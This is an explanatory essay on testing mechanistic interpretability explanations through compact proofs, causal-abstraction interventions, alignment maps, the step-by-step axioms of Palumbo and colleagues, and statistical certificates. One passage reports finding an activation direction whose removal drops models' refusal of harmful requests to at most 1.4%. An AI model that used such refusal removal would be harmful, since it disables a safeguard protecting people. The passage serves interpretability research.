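Bassan and colleagues argue that users can gain insight by watching the explanation shrink as the abstract network grows. This seems doubtful. The original network stays the same, so if a pixel remains in the explanation at 10% of the neurons but drops out at 30%, it's because the ranges have narrowed. The order in which pixels disappear therefore depends at least partly on the abstraction.

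Circuits reveal more about the network, since they identify the parts that are enough to reproduce an output. In Méloux and colleagues' terms, this is the "where" of an explanation without the "what". A list of 19 filters does not describe an algorithm, and the guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the filters detect.

Proof length is also harder to use as a sign of understanding here. In the max-of-four study, a short proof was impressive because brute force was possible in principle but took far longer. A region of pictures contains infinitely many inputs, so running the network on any finite number of them proves nothing about the rest. Any sound verifier therefore beats brute force, whether or not it uses an explanation. The guarantee may also be largely due to training, since the residual network's developers had trained it to resist changes of up to 2/255, the same radius used in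 the test.

An abstract network would be a better candidate for an explanation if the same merges worked for many pictures and someone could say what the merged neurons had in common. The proofs don't require either condition, and Bassan and colleagues build a new abstraction for each pixel they try to free.

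## How does proof compare with testing by intervention?

The circuits in the previous section came with guarantees but no algorithm. Researchers who want evidence for an algorithm usually intervene: they change an activation inside the network and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were running that algorithm. These tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose as an account of what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm.

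### Matching two causal models

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations. An algorithm is also a causal model, usually with far fewer variables. We intervene on either one by replacing a variable's computed value with a value we choose, then recomputing the variables that depend on it.

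Causal abstraction links the algorithm to the network with a map, which assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons and translates their activations into a value for that variable. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the algorithm has a variable that is true when two inputs x and y are equal, and the network has two neurons that compute ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x). Both neurons output zero when the inputs are equal, and exactly one outputs a positive number otherwise. The map therefore translates two zeros as "true".

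The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two agree under intervention. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. This requirement is much stronger than agreement on ordinary outputs. However, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone doesn't show where the network represents each variable, so the map must also assign separate neurons to each one.

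### One intervention on a small sum

Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers in two steps, s = a + b and then output = s + c. Suppose the network has two hidden neurons,

p = 2a + 2b and q = c,

and outputs p/2 + q. The explanation is that p holds s, and the map divides p by two.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be 1, 2, 3, for which the output is 6, and the source be 4, 5, 9. We run the algorithm on the base but give s its value from the source, which is 9. The algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. We then run the network on the base but copy p from the source, where it is 18. The network outputs 18/2 + 3 = 12, as predicted.

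A network with p = 2b + 2c and q = a also outputs the correct sum for every input, so neither a test of its outputs nor a proof about its accuracy could distinguish it from the first network. The intervention can distinguish them because p is 28 on the source, which makes this network output 28/2 + 1 = 15 instead of 12.

A network can also spread a variable over several neurons. If p = a + b + c and q = a + b − c, and the output is p, then neither neuron holds a + b, but half their sum equals it. To intervene, we rewrite the activations as s = (p + q)/2 and c = (p − q)/2, swap s, and convert back. On the base input, p = 6 and q = 0, so s = 3 and c = 3. Changing s to 9 gives p = 12 and q = 6, and the output is again 12. Researchers call this reversible change of coordinates an alignment map. They usually find one with distributed alignment search, which trains the map so that the results of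 interventions match the algorithm's.

### Scores instead of exact agreement

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. They test a sample of pairs and use only activations that occur on some real input.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests an explanation by making changes that should have no effect if the explanation is right. Researchers replace an activation with its value on a random input that is equivalent according to the explanation. In the first sum network, they could replace p on the input 1, 2, 3 with its value on 0, 3, 8, because a + b is 3 for both inputs. The output should stay at 6. If such swaps harm the network's performance, the explanation has left out something important.

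*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) discusses a weakness that both methods share. Suppose a network stores 1/x at some point, but the explanation is that it stores x. Two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so swapping the stored values between inputs always has the predicted result. Neither method detects the error, because both compare only final outputs.

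Interventions can also leave a part's role unclear. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that the same effect may fit different accounts of what a part does, as happened with the coset explanation of the group-operation networks. A weak effect can mislead too, because when researchers remove attention heads (separate units of attention within a layer), later parts of the network sometimes make up for some of the loss.

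### When the map does the algorithm's work

A more flexible alignment map can only make a perfect match easier to find. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this goes. If the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem covers interventions that use values from real inputs, and it has five assumptions:

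- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with text or digital images.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because an activation that identifies the input contains enough information to compute the algorithm's variables, whether or not the network computes them. After an intervention, the map only has to pick an activation that makes the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

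The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second, at least in exact arithmetic. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

They also trained such maps. In one task, a language model reads about two people and has to name the one who receives something. After "Anna and Ben were at the park. Ben gave a ball to", the answer is "Anna". The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The models, from the Pythia family, had 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones learned the task, but with a nonlinear map the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of every size when their parameters were still random. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout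 training, although the model only began to solve the task around step 3,000.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it. In a smaller task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, one of three algorithms stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small for that algorithm.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, whose scores followed the model's real performance more closely in the language model experiments. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitively appealing but say they can't justify it formally. There is growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which linear maps would miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

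A better reply is to demand that the map work on new kinds of input. The nonlinear maps generalised to unseen sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were absent from the training sentences, so someone still has to decide how different the new inputs should be. Geiger and colleagues also recommend studying which maps to allow together with generalisation and prediction. They compare the problem to an older one in philosophy, the argument that under a loose enough mapping almost any physical system carries out almost any computation.

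Linear maps are not safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly follows "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" with "is". Add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. With invented numbers, let this neuron be −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". Let the direction that controls the verb be −1 for singular and 1 for plural:

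| | Gender neuron | Verb direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" (base) | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| "The woman" (source) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The alignment map treats the sum as a single feature. Swapping this feature raises the sum by 6, and the map splits the increase equally between the gender neuron and the verb direction. The verb direction becomes positive, so the model outputs "are". The subject's gender therefore seems to control whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

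In this example, an ordinary run would show that the algorithm is false, because the model still follows "the woman" with "is". But Sutter and colleagues found similar features in real language models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

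Searching through alignment maps can therefore raise a false algorithm's score, but searching through explanations can't raise a sound verifier's bound above the true value.

### Checking every step

Palumbo and colleagues propose a stricter test, modelled on abstract interpretation, that also compares what happens inside the network. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. An abstraction map turns activations into the explanation's symbols, and a concretisation map turns symbols back into activations. In the first sum network, abstraction divides p by two and concretisation multiplies s by two.

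They then set out four axioms, each of which must hold on a random input with probability at least 1 − ε:

| | One step alone | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states match | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Final output survives replacement | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

To check component equivalence, researchers translate the network's activations before a step into symbols, apply the explanation's version of that step, and compare the result with the network's translated activations after the step. For prefix equivalence, they run the explanation from the original input, so earlier mistakes carry over. For the replaceability axioms, they convert the explanation's result back into activations, run the rest of the network on them, and check whether the final output is the same.

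The check is statistical. Researchers count the failures on a test set and use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard formula, to find an upper limit on ε with 95% confidence. Even with no failures on 80,000 inputs, the limit is 0.0000374 rather than zero.

### A network that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₃", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Their puzzles had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network answered 99.76% of test puzzles correctly.

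Their explanation has three steps. The first layer groups the tokens into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the clauses against the 32 possible assignments of true and false. One neuron, for example, is active when the puzzle allows x₀ to be true and the other four variables false. The network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

The evidence for the first step includes a small worst-case calculation of the kind used in compact proofs. Palumbo and colleagues used the weights to derive limits on the attention shares that hold for every puzzle. The second variable in a clause always attends mostly to its own clause, except in the first clause, where the remaining attention goes to an uninformative bracket.

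These are the upper limits on the error rates for the full explanation:

| Axiom | Read clauses | Test assignments | Combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The explanation is weakest at the middle step, where it gets the pattern of active neurons wrong on up to 18.2% of puzzles. Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler account of these neurons, in which each one responds to any of a few assignments. This raised the middle error to 30.9% but lowered the final error from 1.3% to 0.3%. A test of outputs alone would therefore have favoured the simpler account, even though it describes the neurons less well.

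The results here also depend on the choice of maps. The abstraction map counts a neuron as active above 0.5, but the concretisation map sets every active neuron to 2. Without this boost, replacing the first two steps changed the network's answer on up to 24.9% of puzzles instead of 1.3%. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that with unrestricted maps, even their axioms can't distinguish a network that stores x from one that stores 1/x. Restricting the maps to linear ones can reveal the difference.

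In a second case study, the result depended heavily on what counted as a match. Palumbo and colleagues checked an earlier explanation of a network that adds numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The explanation passed perfectly when they treated internal states as equal if they had the same effect on the output. When they instead rounded the values in the middle step to one decimal place, the error limit on the equivalence axioms was 100%.

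### Why small errors can add up

Checking each step separately gives only a weak guarantee about the whole explanation. If each of k steps fails on a fraction ε of inputs, the whole explanation may fail on a fraction as large as kε, because the failures could all fall on different inputs. With ε at 1%, this bound is 5% for five steps and 100% for a hundred, at which point it is vacuous. Even if the failures were independent, all hundred steps would be right on only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of inputs. For replaceability, even the kε bound requires strong extra assumptions, such as that every step of the network is reversible.

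Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by deliberately corrupting their own explanation. They gave each clause from the first step a 1% chance of being replaced with a random one. Since a puzzle has ten clauses, the first step failed on up to about 9.5% of puzzles, and the final error rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. The component checks on the second and third steps gave the same results as before.

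Errors can also shrink. The 18.2% mismatch in the middle step leads to a final error of only 1.3%, because the last step needs just one sufficiently active neuron, so a mistake about another often doesn't change the result. Researchers can't tell whether errors will grow or shrink by checking the steps separately, so they have to test the explanation from start to finish.

### How many experiments does a claim need?

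An intervention score is an estimate, and a small sample can make a false claim look true. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out how many experiments it takes to limit this risk. (This is a different team from the He and colleagues who studied how training shapes group-operation networks.) They define a certificate as a rule for when to stop experimenting and assert a claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it must be at most α, which they usually set at 5%.

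The number of experiments depends on what they call the information distance, D*. Among all the mechanisms that would make the claim false, take the one that is hardest to distinguish from the real network. D* is the average amount of evidence that one experiment provides against it, if the researcher chooses the experiments as well as possible. If D* is zero, no number of experiments can certify the claim. Otherwise, a certificate that is sure to succeed needs on average at least

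log(1/α) / D*

experiments, and He and colleagues prove that a good design approaches this limit as α gets smaller.

Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of attention heads transfers the answer from one prompt to another more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 97%, the hardest alternative to rule out is a rate of exactly 90%, so

D* = 0.97 × log(0.97/0.90) + 0.03 × log(0.03/0.10) ≈ 0.037.

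With α at 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, and the certificate needs at least 82 experiments on average. It needs about 1,260 if the true rate is 92% and about 5,200 if it is 91%, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of experiments.

D* is zero when two networks behave identically and the experimenter can observe only behaviour. This matters because training often produces networks that behave alike but work differently. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of one Pythia model that differed only in their random seed. All ten models were 91% to 99% accurate at naming the recipient, as in the example with Anna and Ben. In two of them, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer. Others needed two or three, and for one the smallest set the search found had five.

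### Auditing larger models

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were naming the recipient, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. The team used a search to find small candidate sets of attention heads, and ran a pilot study to estimate how often swapping each set transferred the answer. Before the main experiment, they registered claims of the form "at most k heads are enough", along with how much work they predicted it would take to certify each one.

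The audit certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. The certificates took 340,000 interventions in total, compared with 8 million for the search and the pilot study.

Ordinary estimates were much less reliable than the certificates. In tests on six small GPT-2 models, He and colleagues measured every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and accepted a claim if any set passed the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, they still accepted it 38% of the time, or 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. With hundreds of candidates, some set is likely to score above its true value by luck. The certificates allow for this, and none supported such a claim in 3,600 simulated audits.

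Showing that no smaller set works takes more computation, because the certificate has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. In six of the sixteen combinations of model and task, the two kinds of certificate together established the exact number of heads needed. For example, recalling capital cities takes exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and exactly three in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models from the same family.

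The team also certified a claim about refusals. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, they found a direction in the activations whose removal reduced the refusal rate, which had ranged from 65% to 91%, to at most 1.4%. Each certificate took at most 200 interventions.

These results are impressive for models of this size, but the claims are modest. "Three heads are enough to carry the answer" identifies a place in the network without describing an algorithm. A certificate also protects only against bad luck in sampling. He and colleagues suggest applying the method to learned directions, but a direction could have a valid certificate and still be a parasite feature, because intervening on it would succeed as often as claimed.

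### Three kinds of evidence

| | Compact proof | Intervention score | Statistical certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Every input in a stated set | The sampled pairs | A stated distribution, on average |
| Main assumptions | Exact arithmetic, and the worst case for anything unexplained | Typical samples, and a map that doesn't do the algorithm's work | Independent random samples, with up to a 5% chance of a false claim |
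| Subject of the claim | Behaviour | Mechanism | Mechanism, as defined by an intervention |
| Size reached | Very small networks | Billions of parameters | 7.6 billion parameters |

The difference in size comes largely from the first two rows. A certificate for the 90% threshold can leave out rare inputs, but a proof has to cover them. The work needed for the certificate depends on the gap to the threshold rather than on the number of possible prompts.

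The difference in subject is less fundamental, because a proof can also be about interventions, as with the patching guarantee of Hadad and colleagues. In principle, the same kind of proof could show that a network matches an algorithm under every interchange intervention. It would cover all pairs of inputs instead of a sample, but a contrived alignment map could still make the result hold for the wrong algorithm.

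## Is whatever suffices for a proof an explanation?

If a sound proof can hold for the wrong algorithm, whatever makes a proof possible may not explain the network. The case for the proof test starts with soundness, because a verifier checks everything it takes from an explanation against the weights, so the bound never depends on an unchecked claim. The limit on length also excludes explanations that only list what the network does on each input.

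Gross told Filan that he had some extreme explanations in mind when he developed the test. One is the whole network, which passes causal scrubbing perfectly. Another is "it computes the maximum", which may be true but doesn't describe how. Neither earns any credit on the proof test, because someone who wants to prove that the network is accurate still has to run it on every input.

This matters most when programs write the explanations. OpenAI has used one language model to label the neurons of another, and Gross pointed out that it is hard to know how much to trust the labels. A program that must produce a short proof of a tight bound can't succeed by writing labels that merely sound plausible.

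Gross also called finding reasonably short proofs "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can do it without understanding the network. When he got stuck shortening a proof, he usually found something about the network that he hadn't understood. But the person who finds a proof may understand more than the proof contains, so this doesn't show that everything sufficient for a proof is an explanation.

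### Explaining by deriving

The idea that explaining something means deriving it is much older than the proof test. In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a sound deductive argument with at least one general law among its premises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate what counts as a law by contrasting "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with a coincidence, such as every member of some school board being bald.

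A compact proof has the form that Hempel and Oppenheim described for explanations. The argument Q holds for every network of a given design, so it serves as the law. The weights are the particular facts, and the conclusion is a bound on accuracy. The best-known objection to their view therefore applies to compact proofs.

Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, we can derive that the shadow is 10 metres long, and this explains the length of the shadow. We can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, and that derivation is just as sound and just as short, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that high.

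A network can have the same problem. The two-number network from the first section computes roughly b + ReLU(a − b), so it starts with b and adds the amount, if any, by which a is larger. Someone might instead explain that it starts with a and adds the amount by which b is larger:

a + ReLU(b − a).

This is wrong, because the network's hidden neuron is active when a is larger, not when b is. But the two formulas are equal for all a and b, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The trained network is therefore just as close to the wrong formula as to the right one. Either formula lets us certify all 4,096 pairs, and using the wrong one only adds a line of algebra to the proof.

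A proof about interventions would expose the mistake. If we set the hidden neuron to zero, the network outputs b, but the wrong explanation predicts a.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic explanations so that the wrong formula doesn't count as one. An explanation has to be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace the steps from cause to effect, and make claims that could turn out to be false. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they say that a non-vacuous bound generally requires an explanation of this causal kind. The wrong formula is an exception, since it gets the causal steps backwards and still gives a perfect bound.

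Philosophers of mathematics similarly debate whether some proofs explain their theorems while others only establish them. For example, we can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them from both ends, which gives fifty pairs that each add up to 101, or 5,050 in total. We can also prove by induction that the first n numbers add up to n(n + 1)/2. The formula holds for n = 1, and if it holds for n, adding n + 1 to the sum shows that it also holds for n + 1.

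Both proofs take a few lines, but many people feel that only the pairing shows why the total is 5,050, partly because induction requires knowing the formula in advance. Length doesn't capture this difference, whether it lies in the proofs themselves or in how people read them.

### Proofs that teach little

Brute force is the clearest example of a proof that doesn't help anyone understand the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the complete record of a network's arithmetic on an input the "straightforward explanation". This record is a formal proof that the network gives a certain output, and it meets all their conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. They still don't consider it a good explanation, mainly because it compresses nothing.

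The proof test also requires the proof to be short, which rules out brute force. But a proof can be much shorter than brute force and still depend little on what the network learned, as with the cubic proof for the max-of-four networks.

The cubic proof is therefore a fairer baseline than brute force for judging what an explanation of the trained network adds. The best sub-cubic proof by Gross and colleagues takes a sixteenth as much arithmetic as the cubic proof but lowers the bound from 95% to 70%. That trade is much less impressive than the one against brute force, although the saving in arithmetic should grow with the range of numbers.

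Gross suggested to Filan that an explanation could instead be judged by how close its proof comes to the shortest possible length. He thinks an explanation is pretty good if checking its proof takes little more work than reading every weight and every input once. The integration account of modular addition roughly meets this standard for the part of the network it covers. But it left out the neurons' second frequency, so even an incomplete explanation can yield a proof of nearly the shortest possible length.

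### Two properties, two abstractions

An explanation that suffices to prove one property may leave out most of the mechanism. For example, to prove that the output of the exact two-number network, b + ReLU(a − b), is never less than b, we only need to know that the output is b plus something that isn't negative. To prove that raising a never lowers the output, we only need to know that the ReLU term never falls when a rises.

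Both descriptions give exact results with almost no computation, but neither includes the fact that the network outputs the larger number. Even together they don't imply it, because a network that outputs a + b also has both properties when a and b aren't negative.

An abstraction that suffices to prove one property often doesn't suffice to prove another. When Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz merged neurons, they needed one simplified network to prove an upper bound and another to prove a lower bound. Wu and colleagues' account of group multiplication gave tight bounds on accuracy for many networks but no meaningful bound on the loss.

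One could reply that every explanation answers a particular question. If someone asks why the output is never less than b, "because a ReLU is never negative" is a complete answer, and the rest of the mechanism is irrelevant. This seems right, but it means that sufficing for a proof can only show that a description explains a property, not that it explains the network. To show the latter, researchers need a property that few other mechanisms would satisfy.

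Gross is more optimistic about weak properties. He told Filan that the more compact a proof is, the less the exact theorem matters, because compression tends to go with generalisation. The two-number network is a counterexample, since its shortest proofs are about its least informative properties. His claim is more plausible when the property is hard to prove any other way.

Ladner and Althoff describe an extreme case of a property that is too easy to satisfy. An interpretable stand-in for a language model could score perfectly for stability under paraphrase by having the same features active on every input, whatever the model does. Those features would give no information about the model, so Ladner and Althoff also certify how closely the stand-in matches it.

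### Short is not the same as readable

Compact proofs are short only in comparison with brute force. The sub-cubic proofs for the max-of-four networks still take about two million arithmetic operations. Nobody would read all of these, but people can read the general argument and the program that does the arithmetic.

A proof also has to deal with error terms, which people usually leave out of explanations. Gross told Filan that "essentially all" of the work in a proof goes into them. He compared this to explaining how a person grows. A biologist would describe the growth processes, but a proof would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses. A proof's length therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to rule out interference.

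A longer description of a network can lead to a shorter proof. A sparse autoencoder often has many more features than the layer it describes has activations, so it makes the description bigger. It may still shorten a proof, because only a few features are active on each input. Gross distinguishes compressing the network from compressing the record of its computation, and compact proofs measure how well the record is compressed. A reader who wants a brief description may care more about compressing the network.

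He hopes that people will be able to read sufficiently short proofs, or that some automated process will translate them back into intuition. The idea that compression helps readers has some support. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which compressing a model's structure guarantees more concise explanations that are closer to how people think. However, this result is about compressing the model's structure, not a proof about its behaviour.

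Ladner and Althoff found that making a stand-in easier to verify can also make it simpler. They retrained a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 so that a verifier could prove it stayed close to the model. The certified difference fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9. A shorter list of features is easier to read, though the features aren't necessarily more meaningful. The list also wasn't very stable, since only two or three of the top twenty features provably survived a paraphrase.

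### What robustness proofs rely on

Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, examined what existing proofs look like to a person. A proof that ordinary software is correct often contains a meaningful fact about the program, such as a relationship that a loop preserves. A proof about a neural network usually consists instead of complicated geometric shapes that enclose the values of thousands of neurons.

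The proofs concerned robustness, meaning that an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes by up to a small amount. Banerjee and colleagues looked at the last layer before the output. For each neuron there, a verifier computes a range of values over all the altered images, and they call this range a proof feature.

They then ranked the features by priority, which is the size of the neuron's effect on the margin multiplied by the largest absolute value in its range. A neuron with a range of 0 to 4 and an effect of 0.5 gets a priority of 2, while one with a range of 0 to 1 and an effect of 3 gets 3. Because the direction of the effect doesn't count, a neuron that works against the right answer can also rank highly.

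To find a small set of features, their program keeps the top half of the ranking, removes the other neurons by setting their outgoing weights to zero, and checks whether the verifier can still prove the property. If it can, the program discards the lower half and tries to shrink the top half. If it can't, the program keeps the whole top half and searches the lower half for the other neurons the proof needs. With eight neurons of which the top three are needed, it would try the top four, then the top two, then the top three. Because each check halves the candidates, a layer of 1,000 neurons takes only about ten checks.

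Banerjee and colleagues compared networks with four kinds of training. Standard training uses ordinary images. Adversarial training adds images that an attack has altered to cause mistakes. Certified training rewards the network for being easy to verify, and the fourth kind combines the adversarial and certified approaches. These are the average numbers of neurons that remained, with pixel changes of up to 0.02 for handwritten digits and 0.2/255 for CIFAR-10 photographs:

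| Training | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.0 of 100 | 11.1 of 100 |
| Adversarial | 6.0 of 1,000 | 9.7 of 100 |
| Combined | 3.5 of 100 | 9.0 of 250 |
| Certified | 6.2 of 100 | 5.3 of 256 |

The ranking made a large difference. For the standard digit network, removing neurons in random order left an average of 20 instead of 2.

Banerjee and colleagues examined what the top feature depended on by calculating how the middle of its range would move if each pixel could vary a little more. In standard networks, the feature depended on parts of the object and on the background. Adversarial training removed some of the background. Certified training removed most of it, but also removed some parts of the object that a person would consider important. The combined training kept more of the object while still filtering out background.

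A valid proof can rest on pixels that mean nothing to people. The standard digit network is the most striking example, because it needed the fewest neurons and its top feature still depended partly on the background. A small set of features is easier to inspect but isn't necessarily sensible.

The small sets also suffice only for a trimmed network. After the program removes 98 neurons, the two that remain are enough to prove robustness. In the original network, the other 98 still affect the output, so a proof has to assume their worst-case effect. "Sufficient" here means that the claim holds when the other neurons are set to zero, which is a weaker condition than holding under the pessimal ablation in a compact proof.

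The comparison of the four kinds of training relies mainly on looking at pictures for representative images, so it doesn't measure how often the pattern holds. The choice of verifier doesn't seem to matter much, since different verifiers gave the same top feature in more than 95% of cases. This is not very surprising, because the ranking depends partly on the final layer's weights, which are the same for every verifier.

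Banerjee and colleagues believe that a trustworthy network should have proofs that match how people see the image. It is reasonable to want this from the network, but it shouldn't be a condition on the explanation. If a network uses the background to recognise a digit, a true explanation has to mention the background, even if that looks odd. Certified training shows the opposite risk, that selecting networks for provability may favour ones that ignore useful parts of the image.

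### Length and the choice of method

A proof's length also depends on the proof system. Some proof assistants accept a step that amounts to "run this program and look at the result". A brute-force proof written this way could fit on one line and still take hours to check. Gross therefore told Filan that either proofs need to be in a first-order system, a basic kind of logic, or researchers should measure checking time instead of length.

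Counting arithmetic operations mostly deals with this, but the count still depends on what mathematicians know. A faster way to multiply matrices would shorten many proofs, but we would learn nothing new about the networks.

The choice of bounding method has a larger effect in practice. In the max-of-four study by Gross and colleagues, the mean+diff trick doubled one bound, and the max row-diff trick raised another from almost nothing to 63%. A researcher who knew a better inequality could therefore make the worse of two explanations look better.

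The best reply is to compare explanations using the same set of tricks, which is realistic because the max-of-four tricks carried over to other tasks. Some tricks also depend on the explanation. For example, the mean+diff trick helped because the last number hardly matters, which is part of the explanation, so the explanation deserves some credit for the doubled bound. It is harder to credit the explanation for the jump to 63%, where only the method of bounding changed.

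Even a shared set of tricks may suit one kind of explanation better than another. Proof length is therefore most useful for comparing similar explanations of the same network, and much less useful as an absolute measure of understanding.

### What the test measures

Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues", qualities that philosophers of science have treated as signs that an explanation is true. They conclude that testing explanations with compact proofs takes many of these virtues into account.

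The clearest link is between accuracy, meaning how well an explanation fits the observations, and the tightness of the bound. Precision is how much an explanation rules out. For example, "dropped objects fall" is less precise than "dropped objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared". Precision matters in proofs because a vague description allows worse cases, which the proof must cover. If we know only that a max-of-four network attends more to larger numbers, a 39 might get almost as much attention as a 40. If we know that each step up multiplies the attention by 3.4, we can bound how much the 39 distorts the output.

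The match is looser for simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure a proof's simplicity by the computation needed to check it, and they largely equate the proof with the explanation. The autoencoder and error-term examples show why equating them is questionable. A one-sentence explanation may need a long proof because the network is messy.

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details makes it worse. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter, but a different god with a different grievance would explain winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis can't be replaced so easily. A verifier partly tests whether an explanation is hard to vary, since a wrong detail often loosens the bound. But swapping a and b in the explanation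 of the two-number network left the bound unchanged.

An explanation is fruitful if it predicts things nobody had observed when it was proposed, as general relativity predicted the bending of starlight that astronomers measured in 1919. A proof covers only the inputs and the property in its theorem, so the bound doesn't reflect whether the explanation correctly predicts anything else.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to appeal to general laws about neural networks. A compact proof does contain a general argument, but that argument is a law about the network's design, not about what training tends to produce, so it would hold equally well for a network with random weights.

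The test also doesn't measure unification, which is the ability to account for several separate observations at once. Wu and colleagues' explanation of group multiplication did this well because it also accounted for which representations the networks tend to learn, but the bounds on accuracy would have been the same if it hadn't.

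## Why do the bounds fail on larger networks?

A proof has to assume the worst about whatever an explanation leaves out. This lowers the bound somewhat in a small network, but in a larger one each step can magnify the worst case from the step before, so the bound may become vacuous even if the real errors stay tiny. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors, meaning errors with no known pattern that would limit how they add up.

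### Four small leftovers

The problem already appears in the max-of-four networks. Their attention table is a product of four matrices, two that turn numbers into activations and two that compare the results. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, and what remained looked like random noise.

A proof has to limit the product of these four leftovers, because it could shift attention from one number to another. In the network they studied most closely, the largest such shift is just under 1.85. This is harmless, since raising a number by one adds about 7 to its score on the same scale. (The figure of 1.24 per step given earlier applies after the network divides the scores by √32.)

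Finding the true shift means multiplying out all four matrices, which the shortest proofs have to avoid. There are several ways to get an upper limit instead:

| Method | Limit on the shift | Equivalent steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Max row-diff trick, with some of the matrices multiplied out | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
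| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff trick, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied together | 2,732 | 390 |

The numbers only go from 0 to 63, so a proof that relied on the limit of 390 steps couldn't even rule out that the network attends more to 0 than to 63. The limit of 97 is better, but it still leaves doubt about any two numbers less than 14 apart. This is why the quadratic attention proofs gave such low accuracy bounds.

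The last row of the table shows that the loss comes from ignoring how terms cancel. A matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norms of the four leftovers multiply to 1,932, but the norm of their product is only about 12. Each entry of a product is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms all have the same size and sign, the sum is 32 times as large as one term, but if the signs are random, it is typically only √32, or about 5.7, times as large. Assuming the worst case therefore overestimates the norm by a factor of about 5.7 per multiplication, or about 180 over three multiplications. The observed factor is about 160.

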